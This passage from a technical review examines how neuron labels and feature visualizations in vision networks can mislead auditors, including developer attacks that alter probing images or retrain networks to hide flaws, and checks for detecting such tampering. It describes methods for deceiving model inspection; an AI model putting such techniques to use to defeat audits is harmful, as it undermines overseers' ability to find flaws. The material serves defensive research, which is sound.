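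These studies all measured pictures, and none reports running a labelling method on the altered network. The gender experiment used MILAN, but only to select the 200 units beforehand. The closest substitute is a CLIP-based score that Nanfack and colleagues used to measure how far the subject of the top images had shifted. For AlexNet's fifth layer, the score was 0.25 in the altered network and 0.001 after ordinary retraining. This shows that the subject changed, but not what label a tool would have produced.

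The likely effect on text labels depends on which images each tool uses. MILAN uses a unit's 15 top images, so if those are all goldfish, its description would probably mention fish. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA also start from top images, though their later tests might reveal other things the unit responds to. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect use many more images, so a few goldfish at the top of the ranking should affect them less. If the probing dataset contains no goldfish, most of the old top images may return.

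Attacks on visualizations alone should hardly affect any of these labels, because the tools use photographs or realistic generated pictures, and the altered units respond to photographs much as they did before. The attacks would mislead a person or a vision-language model that names a unit by looking at its visualization. A similar attack might work with pictures from an image generator. A classifier that can detect generated pictures could in principle make a unit respond to them differently, and LINE and MAIA would then base their conclusions on behaviour that never occurs on photographs. Nobody appears to have tried this.

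### Would a developer do it?

Geirhos and colleagues describe a startup that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, but say they don't know whether this could become realistic. In most cases, they wouldn't expect anyone to have tampered with a network. They built their attacks mainly as a proof of concept, to motivate a theorem and a similarity test that concern unaltered networks. Even so, they conclude that visualizations are not a reliable auditing tool for a third party that did not train the model.

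The other researchers take the audit more seriously. Nanfack and colleagues note that regulation, including rules the European Union was then discussing, might require a developer to open its model to inspection. In their scenario, the model is unfair but performs well, so the developer wants to deploy it. Bareeva and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks only at visualizations and so misses a flaw that could kill people.

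The developer already has the weights needed for such an attack, and the penguin attack took about five minutes on a single graphics processor. None of the studies documents a case outside the laboratory, but a successful attack would be hard to notice.

The stronger reason for doubt is that a developer would gain little from hiding a flaw in the units if the outputs still made it obvious. The weapon detector misclassified every assault rifle, so an auditor who tested it on a few photos of rifles would find the problem without any visualization. Anyone with gender annotations could measure the 77-point gap for baseball players. The deception helps the developer only when the auditor doesn't know what to test or lacks the data to test it, which is also when auditors have the most reason to look inside a model.

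A developer must also guess which tools the auditor will use. Geirhos and colleagues assume a fixed visualization method, and Bareeva and colleagues assume that the developer can predict roughly where the optimization will start. Both assumptions are reasonable if the auditor runs a public software library with its default settings, but much less so if the auditor chooses the methods after the developer has handed over the weights.

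## What the strongest activations cannot show

A label can also be wrong when nobody has altered the images or the network. Most labelling methods infer what a unit does from the images that activate it most strongly, and those images can mislead. An auditor who doesn't know how often this happens may take ordinary mistakes for tampering.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table shows how much of the total change came from the images that activated the unit most.

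| Photographs, ranked by the unit's activation | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN uses only the top 15, and CLIP-Dissect's score depends on about the top 100.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Fifteen photographs are 0.03% of the collection, so each matters about nine times as much as the average one. The total also includes thousands of tiny shifts on photographs that barely activate the unit, which an auditor may reasonably ignore. But a unit's weaker responses can be to a different subject. Unit 136 in the network's last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less to dog-like animals. A label based on its top images would probably mention skiing, and someone searching for units that respond to dogs would miss this one.

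### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem about how little we can learn about a unit from its highest and lowest responses. They treat the unit as a function *f* that turns an image into a number. Feature visualization searches for the image that maximizes *f*, and it can also search for the one that minimizes it. Suppose both searches work perfectly, so we know the most and least activating images and the unit's response to each. We then want to predict its response to some other image.

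A crude method is to guess the midpoint between the two responses every time. The guess can never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no cleverer method is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. For any unit and any prediction rule, there is a unit with the same two extremes for which the rule's error on some image is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

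Nor can any rule reliably predict whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

To see why, imagine a series of pictures in which a bus approaches along an empty road. Let *x* be 0 for the empty road and 1 for a close-up of the bus. Two units respond to these pictures as follows:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.02x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1.98x - 0.98 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 1.98x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.02x + 0.98 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

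Both units respond least (0) to the empty road and most (1) to the close-up. For the picture halfway along, *g* is 0.01 and *h* is 0.99, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. A tool that used only the extremes would label both units "bus", although *g* responds strongly only to close buses and *h* also responds to buses some way off. Geirhos and colleagues use nearly the same pair in their proof, with flat stretches instead of gentle slopes.

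A unit's strongest and weakest activations predict its other responses only under strong assumptions about the unit. If its response is constant, or is a straight-line function of a single number, the two extremes determine it completely. With an input of just two pixels, they can fail to do so. Suppose one unit depends almost entirely on the first pixel being bright, and another almost entirely on the second pixel being dark. Both respond most when the first pixel is white and the second black, and least when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first unit responds strongly and the second weakly.

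A known limit on how fast the response can change also helps if the limit is low. Suppose that in the bus example the response can't change by more than 1.2 times the change in *x*. Halfway along, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6, because it starts at 0 and has to reach 1. This rules out *g* and *h*, whose steepest slope is 1.98. Deep units in ordinary networks probably don't have such a low limit, since changing each pixel by three or four brightness steps is enough to change the labels of many of these units.

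### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case. The large error may occur on only one image, and the possible images include every pattern of random static, so a unit could still be predictable on nearly all photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions of a kind a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces such functions.

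Ordinary units seem to be easier to predict from their visualizations than the theorem's worst case. Geirhos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), who showed people visualizations of a unit's maximum and minimum and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, although the task was fairly easy because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for every unit an observer judges correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualizations that the observer would judge incorrectly. This is true, but it matters only if real networks contain such misleading units. An auditor who distrusts the developer has to allow for them, because a developer can build them deliberately.

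Most labels also draw on more than two images. Geirhos and colleagues extend their argument to top images, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby. But the same reasoning applies to any finite set of images, because an unrestricted function can take any value between the tested images. No labelling method can reasonably be expected to offer a guarantee for every possible image, but a guarantee about typical photographs is more realistic. The error bounds that Yan and colleagues derived hold even for erratic units, because they concern average agreement over randomly drawn photographs. Top images can't support such a bound, since the method picks them for being extreme.

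More images help only if the method uses the extra information they provide. The units *g* and *h* rank the bus pictures in the same order, so if those pictures were the probing dataset, the same ones would pass Network Dissection's relative threshold for both units. Both units would also have the same AUROC, and Kendall's tau between their rankings would be 1. To distinguish them, a method has to use the size of the weaker responses as well as their order.

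### Visualizations and photographs inside an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network, Inception-V1, processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. They used the output units, each of which stands for one class. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as cat photographs do.

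They measured similarity by Spearman's rank correlation, *r*, which is 1 when two images put a layer's activation values in the same order. They then placed each result on a scale set by pairs of photographs:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{visualization, photo}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The first term compares a visualization with photographs of its own class, and the other two compare photographs with each other. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

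The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that the network processes any unusual image differently. To check this, the team recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one containing only things outside the network's classes. Same-class photographs in those collections still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So either the network processes visualizations differently for some other reason, or visualizations are much more unusual for it than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

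The test covered ten randomly chosen classes in one network. The scale also exaggerates small differences in layers where the two kinds of photograph pair have nearly the same correlation, and the team dropped only the layers where the two correlations differed by less than 0.01. Low scores near the input matter less, because a useful visualization could well have different colours and edges from a photograph. That explanation is less convincing for the low scores in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects.

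A visualization with a low score can still be named correctly. The visualization for "cat" does activate the cat output, and a person may correctly recognise a cat in it, but it is poor evidence of how the network gets from a cat photograph to that answer. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct name either. Geirhos and colleagues note that a unit that responds to grass could have a visualization of realistic cows on grass, which would pass. Top images pass automatically because they are photographs, so the mistakes they cause have other sources.

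### Labels that describe something incidental

The images that activate a unit most strongly often share several things, and a labelling method can pick the wrong one. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani and colleagues (April 2026) give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but may get the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. In a sparse autoencoder trained on a CLIP model, they found a feature that responds to spider webs. Older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", since nearly all of its top images contained a spider. But the fifth-highest image showed a web with no spider, and generated pictures of spiders activated the feature only weakly.

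To measure the effect, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures of each label and compared the unit's average activation on them with its highest activation on any real photograph. SemanticLens, an existing method that uses CLIP and only top images, scored 28% on a ResNet-50 and 35% on a ResNet-101. Their own method, which also uses similar images that barely activate the unit, scored 34% and 37% with the same list of possible labels. Across all the networks and word lists, the new method's score was 14% higher than SemanticLens's in relative terms, and 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect's. Incidental features therefore lower label quality moderately on average, but the averages don't show how many units had a thoroughly wrong label.

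The team examined 64 sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP model for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes a way of photographing hair and scalp. But images that barely activated the feature had been taken in the same way. Comparing them with the strongly activating images suggested a different label, "longitudinal nail streaks", which is a visible sign on the body. An auditor who believed the original label might conclude that the model relies on the camera technique and raise a false alarm.

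For the medical model, the team measured how well each label predicted a feature's activations, using a separate dermatology model to judge how well the label fitted each image. SemanticLens's average correlation was 0.16 when candidate labels came only from top images, and rose to 0.20 when the team added candidates from comparing the two kinds of image. CLIP-Dissect's average stayed at 0.23, and the best combination reached 0.25. With so few features, each average has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but even the best labels predicted the activations poorly.

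A label that names something incidental may survive a rerun on clean photographs, unlike one that came from altered images. Most collections of photographs show spiders in webs, so a neuron that responds to webs may well be labeled "spider" again on a second clean collection. Agreement between two clean datasets is therefore good evidence against tampering with the images, but much weaker evidence that the label is right.

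### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Several labelling methods crop or mask an image to show only the region where the unit was active, which assumes that whatever activated the unit is in that region. This assumption is risky in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets every patch take in information from all the others. A patch of bare floor can therefore carry information about an object elsewhere in the picture.

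Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a sparse autoencoder feature, "Despair", from a CLIP vision transformer. It was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the image had contributed to that activation. A spill of pills contributed most, and the feature fired only when a frowning face was also present. A captioning model that saw only the active patch would have described the floor.

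To check these estimates, the team started from a blank image and put back patches of the original a few at a time. The feature's activation recovered much faster when they started with the patches that had the largest estimated contribution than when they started with the most active ones. This held across layers, and there was a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place.

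Han and colleagues then counted how many of the first 100 features in each layer had most active patches that didn't match the patches that caused the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. Sampling error alone puts that share between roughly 9% and 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. The team used a type of autoencoder that trains its first features to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which tends to make them more general.

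The mismatch affects some labelling methods more than others. MILAN's masks and Describe-and-Dissect's crops would both pick out the floor. CLIP-Dissect does not use location and compares words with the whole photograph, which includes the pills and the face.

### Units with several unrelated meanings

Even a correct label can be badly incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition that Stevinson and colleagues studied.

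In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for such units among the 2,048 in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They cropped each unit's top 100 images to the relevant part, used CLIP to sort the crops into two groups, and measured how far apart the groups were. For "a few hundred" units, the groups were clearly separate. One unit responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Most units seemed closer to having a single meaning.

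That count could be too high or too low. CLIP separated the top images of unit 271 into dogs and toy windmills, but the unit seems to respond to the triangular shapes in both dogs' ears and windmills. The method also can't detect a second meaning that appears only at lower activations, like the dogs of unit 136. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a concept. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "airplane" and "airport", which could count as two concepts or as one, "aviation". It also describes a unit that responds to both donuts and carrots, which are harder to group under one concept.

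Other measurements suggest that a single short label is often inadequate. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports that only about 20% of neurons met the criteria for being explainable used in FALCON, an earlier method. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) examined the last layer of DINOv2, a newer vision transformer. It chose the best single concept for each unit and tested how well that concept predicted the unit's activations on photographs that weren't used to choose it. The average correlation was only 0.10. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in a unit's response.

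Bağcı and colleagues then split each unit into parts according to which units in the previous layer had activated it. The parts add up exactly to the original unit, so the network's behaviour stays the same. The average correlation rose to 0.34, which suggests that mixed meanings account for much of the problem. The correlation may still be low because concepts are missing from the list, because the model that judges whether a concept is present makes errors, or because some units don't respond to anything with a name.

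A unit that responds to two different subjects can look as if someone has tampered with it. If about half of its top images show orcas and half show printed letters, a slightly different set of photographs may switch its label from one to the other. Its top images may also look as odd as those of a unit that someone has retrained to respond to goldfish. The retrained AlexNet stood out because goldfish appeared in many channels, whereas each example from the unaltered ResNet-50 has its own unrelated second subject.

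### What top images are good for

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it. They advise always combining it with other methods, including real images.

Top images are still a reasonable source of candidate labels to test. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people could predict a unit's behaviour better from top images than from visualizations. Top images also contained much of the evidence against the wrong labels. Dreyer and colleagues found the orcas and the printed letters by sorting a unit's top images into groups, and the web without a spider was fifth in its feature's ranking. Someone who looked through that feature's top images could have proposed both "spider" and "web", then tested the feature on pictures that contained only one of them.

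## Checking the images and the network for tampering

An auditor who suspects tampering can check the probing images, the network or both. Starting with the images is sensible because most checks on them need few resources and no knowledge of how the network works. Nobody appears to have tested a defence published in 2025 or 2026 on corrupted unit labels. The evidence for most of these checks therefore comes from attacks on class predictions, or from a few examples in the papers that introduced the attacks on units.

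### Looking at the images and measuring accuracy

The two most obvious checks fail. Looking through the images doesn't work because people can't see a change of three brightness steps out of 255.

Measuring the network's accuracy could miss an attack. MILAN uses the network's validation photographs as its probing dataset, so an auditor could check whether the network still classifies them as well as it should. Srivastava and colleagues tested this for the attack that changes unit 191's description from "buses" to "beds", measuring the network's accuracy as they altered more and more photographs. The attack could succeed with very little effect on accuracy, which never fell by as much as 2 percentage points.

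The small number of altered images explains most of this. If an attacker alters 800 of the 36,500 photographs, accuracy can drop by at most 2.2 points, even if the network misclassifies all 800.

A drop of 2 points would still be well outside the sampling error of about a quarter of a point for 36,500 photographs. But to notice the drop, the auditor must know the network's accuracy on the clean photographs, and anyone who has the clean photographs can compare the images directly. Accuracy for individual classes might reveal more, because the altered photographs presumably cluster in scenes such as bedrooms and bus stations, and this dataset has 100 validation photographs per scene. Srivastava and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

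Checking accuracy is no better a way to detect an altered network. The ProxPulse attack, which changes both a unit's top images and its visualization, lowered AlexNet's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Nanfack and colleagues measured accuracy for each class after attacking the fifth layer, they found the loss spread over most classes, so no single class would have stood out.

### Tracing where the images came from

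The auditor can ask the developer who collected the images and what has happened to them since. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies, recommends recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It also recommends a digital signature on the original data and on every revision, made by whoever changed it, and a signed log that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history. This advice was written for data used to train and operate AI systems, but it applies equally well to probing images.

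These records work well against an outsider who alters the files on their way to the auditor, because the hash of the received files won't match the hash of the files the developer sent. They work much less well against a dishonest developer, who can alter the images before signing them, since a signature only shows who approved a file. The log helps only if someone independent started it before the developer had the images.

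The NSA guidance also suggests asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. A certificate makes it easier to hold a developer responsible later, but it doesn't test the images.

### Comparing the images with original copies

If the developer says the images come from a public dataset, the auditor can check them against the published version. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists fingerprints for the Places365 archives in *Source code for torchvision.datasets.places365*. They cover both sizes of the validation set that MILAN used in the bus-to-bed attack. If the developer hands over a complete archive, this check takes a few minutes. The fingerprints use MD5, an old method. People can construct two files with the same MD5 fingerprint, but it is much harder to construct a file that matches a fingerprint someone else has already published.

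PyTorch checks an archive's fingerprint only when it downloads and unpacks the archive. If a folder of unpacked images already exists, it skips this check, so an auditor who loads a developer's folder this way gets no warning about altered photographs. The library does check the lists of file names and categories, but the attacker has no reason to change those.

Archive fingerprints also don't help if the developer supplies individual images, or has resized or recompressed them. The auditor then has to compare pixels, and recompression itself produces small differences. If complete originals are available, discarding the developer's copies and labeling the units with the originals is simpler. The comparison is still useful for finding out whether someone tampered with the images. The attack on Network Dissection alters photographs that contain the old concept or the new one, so the auditor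 might even be able to infer from the altered files which label the developer wanted to hide.

Sometimes originals are available only on request, for example from a hospital's archive. A random sample is then enough to detect tampering on the scale of the bus-to-bed attack. With 2.2% of the images altered, a sample of *n* images contains at least one altered image with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^n$$

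Checking 100 images against independent originals gives an 89% chance of finding an altered one, and checking 200 gives a 99% chance. The chance is lower if the attacker alters fewer images, and a private dataset may have no independent originals.

### Labelling the units again with new images

The most reliable way to undo this kind of corruption is to run the labelling method on photographs the developer has never handled. The unit hasn't changed, so a clean collection with enough buses should restore unit 191's old label. The auditor doesn't need to know how the attack worked.

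Little computation is needed, and neither CLIP-Dissect nor the later version of Network Dissection needs hand-drawn masks. Collecting suitable photographs takes more resources, so the auditor that Srivastava and colleagues imagine relies on the developer's photographs.

A unit's label can change on the new images even without tampering. In the ResNet-18 that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied, about half the labels in a layer differed between two clean datasets. An auditor with two independent image collections can compare both with the developer's images. If the two collections give a unit the same label and the developer's images give a different one, the developer's images are worth checking more closely. If all three give different labels, the unit's label is too unstable to be evidence either way.

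Resampling the developer's own images, as Yan and colleagues do in their bootstrap procedure, is not an adequate check for tampering, because any altered images remain in the pool.

### Compressing or smoothing the images

JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, so they might also remove a perturbation. An auditor with no other images could compress the developer's photographs, rerun the labelling method and see which labels change. Nobody appears to have tried this on unit labels.

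For class predictions, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression substantially raised accuracy on images with perturbations of about one brightness step, though not to the level of clean images. Compression had little effect on images with larger perturbations. The bus-to-bed attack used three brightness steps, so it isn't clear which result applies better to it.

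Compression and blurring can also change labels when nobody has tampered with the images. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that blur changed the responses in a network's first convolutional layer only slightly but changed those in the last layer a great deal. Image attacks change labels most easily in the last layers, so blur is likely to cause false alarms in the layers where the auditor most needs the test.

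Compression looks like the safer choice. The networks in that study were surprisingly resistant to it, though the finding concerns accuracy. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) also suggests that compression is safer. It compared hidden activations on real and AI-generated images, then checked whether poor image quality could explain the difference. Moderate JPEG compression and mild blur did not fully reproduce the difference, but stronger blur came close enough that it could confuse the analysis.

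An auditor who tries compression should apply the same setting to a clean public dataset and count how many labels change. Label changes in the audited images are suspicious only if they exceed that count. An attacker who expects compression can still design a perturbation to survive it.

### Hardening the network and hiding the method

Two other defences aim to prevent the corruption instead of detecting it. One is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images so that small perturbations affect it less. The other is to hide the concept masks and the similarity function, the part of the labelling method that uses those masks to compare a unit's active regions with concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested both defences against Network Dissection. The table shows the percentage of tested units whose label changed to any other label.

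| Network and defence | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 3, ordinary training | 75 | 99 | 99 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3, adversarial training | 41 | 76 | 88 |
| VGG-16, block 5, attacker has the masks | 71 | 96 | 96 |
| VGG-16, block 5, masks hidden | 5 | 23 | 46 |

The team had trained the hardened ResNet-50 against perturbations of 2/255, and the defence helped most at that size. At 4/255, the attack succeeded about as often as it did on the ordinary network at 2/255. Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the perturbation the attacker needed, but people would still struggle to see a change of four brightness steps. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a stronger defence is needed.

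Adversarial training is also little use to an auditor, because it has to happen before the audit. Retraining the network afterwards would change the units the auditor wants to understand, and a developer who plans to corrupt the labels has no reason to train the network this way beforehand. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies class predictions rather than neuron explanations, argues that adversarially trained classifiers share weaknesses with each other and with methods that clean an image before classifying it. An attack on one may therefore also work on the rest.

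Hiding the method did not prevent the attack either, because the attacker can use regions from a clean run in place of the masks. It did cut the success rate from 71% to 5% with a perturbation of 2/255, though the attacker can recover some of the loss with a larger one. Secrecy therefore made more difference than Srivastava and colleagues suggest when they call it unviable as a defence. An auditor would do better to keep the choice of new photographs secret, because an attacker can't alter images they never handle.

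### Comparing the network with a reference

If the images pass, or if new photographs produce labels that still look wrong, the auditor can check the network. The easiest check is to list its layers and connections, which would expose the extra parts that Geirhos and colleagues added to standard networks. Bareeva and colleagues think such additions are easy to find, since anyone who can make feature visualizations already has full access to the model.

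The check misses attacks that change only the values of existing weights. If the developer claims to use a published model without further training, the auditor can compare the weights in use with the published ones. In most audits, though, the developer has trained the model for their own purposes, and no outsider has an untampered version to compare it with.

### Comparing visualizations with top images

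Bareeva and colleagues propose detecting their own attack by looking at the real images that activate the unit most. The attack is designed to preserve the unit's response to photographs, so a unit that responds to rifles should still have them among its top images even if its visualization now shows a penguin.

They measured how well the top images survived by comparing the top 100 before and after the attack. Their measure, the Jaccard similarity, is the same ratio as IoU but applied to sets of images. If two sets of 100 share *s* images, it is

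$$J = \frac{s}{200 - s}$$

For the rifle direction in the weapon detector, *J* was 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 images stayed the same. For the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50, which the team had altered to produce a visualization of a Dalmatian, *J* was 0.56, so about 72 images stayed the same.

None of the rifle direction's top 100 images showed a gentoo penguin. One Dalmatian appeared for the wolf spider output, and it ranked first, so an auditor who looked only at that image would have found the false visualization confirmed. In some of the other networks, the attack changed the top nine images considerably. Looking at 100 images instead of nine takes little extra work, and the team reports that sampling more widely from the top of the ranking often recovers the original concept.

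The overlap figures require the original network, which an auditor often doesn't have. They show that the method should work, but the auditor can apply only the simpler version, comparing the visualization with the top images inside the network the developer supplied. Several things can go wrong with that comparison:

- The image collection must contain the hidden concept. Bareeva and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation photographs plus 40 pictures of assault rifles and 40 of gentoo penguins. They warn that their method relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of image.
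- A mismatch can be innocent. A unit may respond to two unrelated subjects, with one dominating its visualization and the other its top images. Nobody has reported how often the check would raise a false alarm on untampered networks.
- The developer may have altered the top images as well.

The same comparison could expose altered probing images. A visualization doesn't use the probing dataset, so unit 191's visualization should still resemble buses when its top images from the developer's collection show beds. This check would take the auditor almost no work, but nobody seems to have tested it.

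Switching to another visualization method helps less. For the altered broccoli output of a vision transformer, MACO, a newer method that restricts which parts of the image the optimization can change, also produced pictures closer to "sea lions" than to "broccoli". The attack relies on a predictable starting point, so an auditor might avoid the altered region by starting the optimization from an unusual image, such as a photograph. Bareeva and colleagues don't report trying this.

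Visualizations of other units don't reveal the attack either. The team compared visualizations of ten other outputs before and after altering the wolf spider output. For nine of them, similarity to the original visualizations changed by no more than 0.03. For the hammerhead shark, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82, but an auditor would need the original network to measure that drop.

### When both kinds of picture are false

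Comparing a unit's top images with its visualization does not detect ProxPulse, because the attack changes both. It retrains the network so that units respond strongly to a few chosen photographs and to everything close to them. Those photographs then appear among the top images, and the optimization that makes the visualization also ends up near them. The top images and the visualization may therefore agree and still misrepresent most of what the unit does.

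However, the published version of the attack leaves a different trace. It used the same two target photographs for every channel in a layer, so nearly all the visualizations looked alike. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the average CLIP similarity between pairs of visualizations was 0.98, compared with 0.87 after an earlier attack that replaced top images but had little effect on visualizations. An auditor who looked at a dozen channels side by side would surely notice. An attacker could avoid this by altering only a few channels or by choosing different photographs for each, though the published results don't show how well that would work.

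### Pruning the network to a circuit

Pruning the network to a unit's circuit can remove the false visualization. The method that Nanfack and colleagues used scores every filter in the earlier layers by

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K_w K_h} \sum_{p,q} \left| w_{p,q} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{p,q}} \right|$$

Here *w* stands for the weights in a filter of width *K*<sub>w</sub> and height *K*<sub>h</sub>, and *f* is the unit's response to an image. Each term estimates how much the response would change if that weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 contributes 0.1, while another weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.005.

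The team applied this to channel 37 in AlexNet's fifth layer after a ProxPulse attack. With all the weights, the channel's visualization looked nothing like the original. When they kept only 30% of the weights, the added patterns disappeared and the visualization again resembled the original. This is probably because the scores depend on ordinary training photographs, and the attack's changes matter for few of those. The attack barely changed the scores. For ten randomly chosen channels, the rankings of earlier filters before and after the attack correlated strongly.

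An auditor could use this without the original network by visualizing a unit at several levels of pruning and looking for a sudden change of subject. This takes much more work than looking at top images, because every unit needs its own scores and several visualizations. The evidence is also thin, mainly pictures for a few channels of an old network. Circuits that kept more than half of the weights reproduced their units' responses well, but the false picture disappeared at 30%. Pruning that much of the network might also change an untampered unit's visualization.

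An attacker can also target the scores, as CircuitBreaker does. However, Nanfack and colleagues didn't show that one attack can both replace a unit's picture and keep the new picture in place after pruning. They call for more work on defences and on more robust ways to find circuits.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers one such way. It searches for circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every possible small change to a set of chosen images. If *C* is the circuit, *G* the full network and *δ* the permitted difference, then

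$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a chosen image}$$

This guarantee would stop someone from making the circuit and the network disagree by slightly changing the chosen images. But it covers only images close to those, and visualizations are usually far from any photograph. It also compares the circuit with the network the auditor received, so a circuit can satisfy the guarantee and still describe a network that someone has altered.

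### Which check catches which corruption

The table lists the checks in roughly the order an auditor would run them. "Possibly" marks cases that follow from how the attack works but that nobody appears to have tested.

| Check | Altered probing images | Altered network | What an attacker who knows the check could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the images | No | No | Keep the changes too small to see |
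| Validation accuracy | No | Rarely | Alter few images, or preserve the network's outputs |
| Records of origin | Only changes made after signing | No | Alter the images before signing them |
| Original copies | Yes, if they exist | No | Supply private images with no public original |
| Labelling again with new images | Yes | Only if the attack depends on particular images | Alter the network instead |
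| Compression or smoothing | Possibly | No | Design perturbations that survive it |
| Listing the network's parts | No | Added parts only | Change only the existing weights |
| Visualization against top images | Possibly | Yes, if only one kind of picture is false | Change both kinds together |
| Visualizations of different units side by side | No | Yes, if many units show the same picture | Alter fewer units, or give each a different picture |
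| Pruning to a circuit | No | In a few published examples | Disturb the scores that decide what to prune |

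## Testing whether a label predicts the unit's responses

An auditor can test a label by checking whether it predicts how the unit responds to new photographs. A unit labeled "bed" should respond to photographs of beds and not to other photographs. Anyone with the network and some new photographs can run this test without knowing how the label was produced. It can catch honest mistakes, which checks for tampering don't address, as well as false labels that those checks miss.

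### A count on 1,000 photographs

Suppose a developer reports that unit 191 detects beds. An auditor collects 1,000 photographs that the developer has never handled, and counts the unit as firing on the 5% that activate it most.

| Photographs | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | 50 | 40 |
| Beds | 50 | 2 |
| Neither | 900 | 8 |

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur on photographs of the thing the label names. Recall is the share of photographs of that thing on which the unit fires. Two of the unit's 50 firings are on beds, so "bed" has a precision of 2/50, or 0.04. Its recall is also 2/50, because the collection contains 50 photographs of beds. The unit fires on 5% of all photographs, so "bed" does no better than a random word. "Bus" has a precision and recall of 40/50, or 0.80. The corrupted label fails, and chance can't explain the gap between the two labels,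 because each figure is based on 50 photographs and the bound that Yan and colleagues derived limits the error to 0.19 with 95% confidence.

The auditor needs both precision, the share of the unit's firings that the label covers, and recall, the share of images matching the label on which the unit fires. Suppose the unit fires on 50 images, of which 40 show buses and 8 show lorries, and the collection contains 50 buses and 150 other vehicles. The label "bus" has a precision and a recall of 40/50, or 0.80. "Vehicle" has a higher precision of 48/50, or 0.96, but its recall is only 48/200, or 0.24, because the unit doesn't fire on most vehicles. If 10 of the buses are red and the unit fires on all of them, "red bus" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 10/50, or 0.20. Intersection over union (IoU) penalises both low precision and low recall. It is 0.67 for "bus", 0.24 for "vehicle" and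 0.20 for "red bus".

Precision also depends on how common buses are in the collection. Here, 5% of the photographs contain a bus, and the unit fires on 10 of the 950 that don't. If only 0.5% of the images the model processes in use contained a bus, the same unit with the same activation threshold would have a precision of about 0.28. An auditor who adds bus photographs to get a reliable estimate of recall should correct the precision for the higher share of buses.

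The test must use new photographs, because the unit does respond to beds in the developer's altered images, so "bed" would pass a test on those. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing a label on different images from those that produced it even when there is no attacker, since a method that searches a long list of words will find one that fits the original images better than it fits others.

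The same count works on a retrained network. If unit 191 has become a bed detector, the label "bed" will pass, as it should. Suppose instead that retraining has pushed goldfish to the top of a peacock unit's ranking without removing its response to peacocks. If the unit now fires on all 20 goldfish in a collection and on 30 peacocks, "goldfish" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.40, a problem that the unit's top images alone would not reveal.

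### Which score to use

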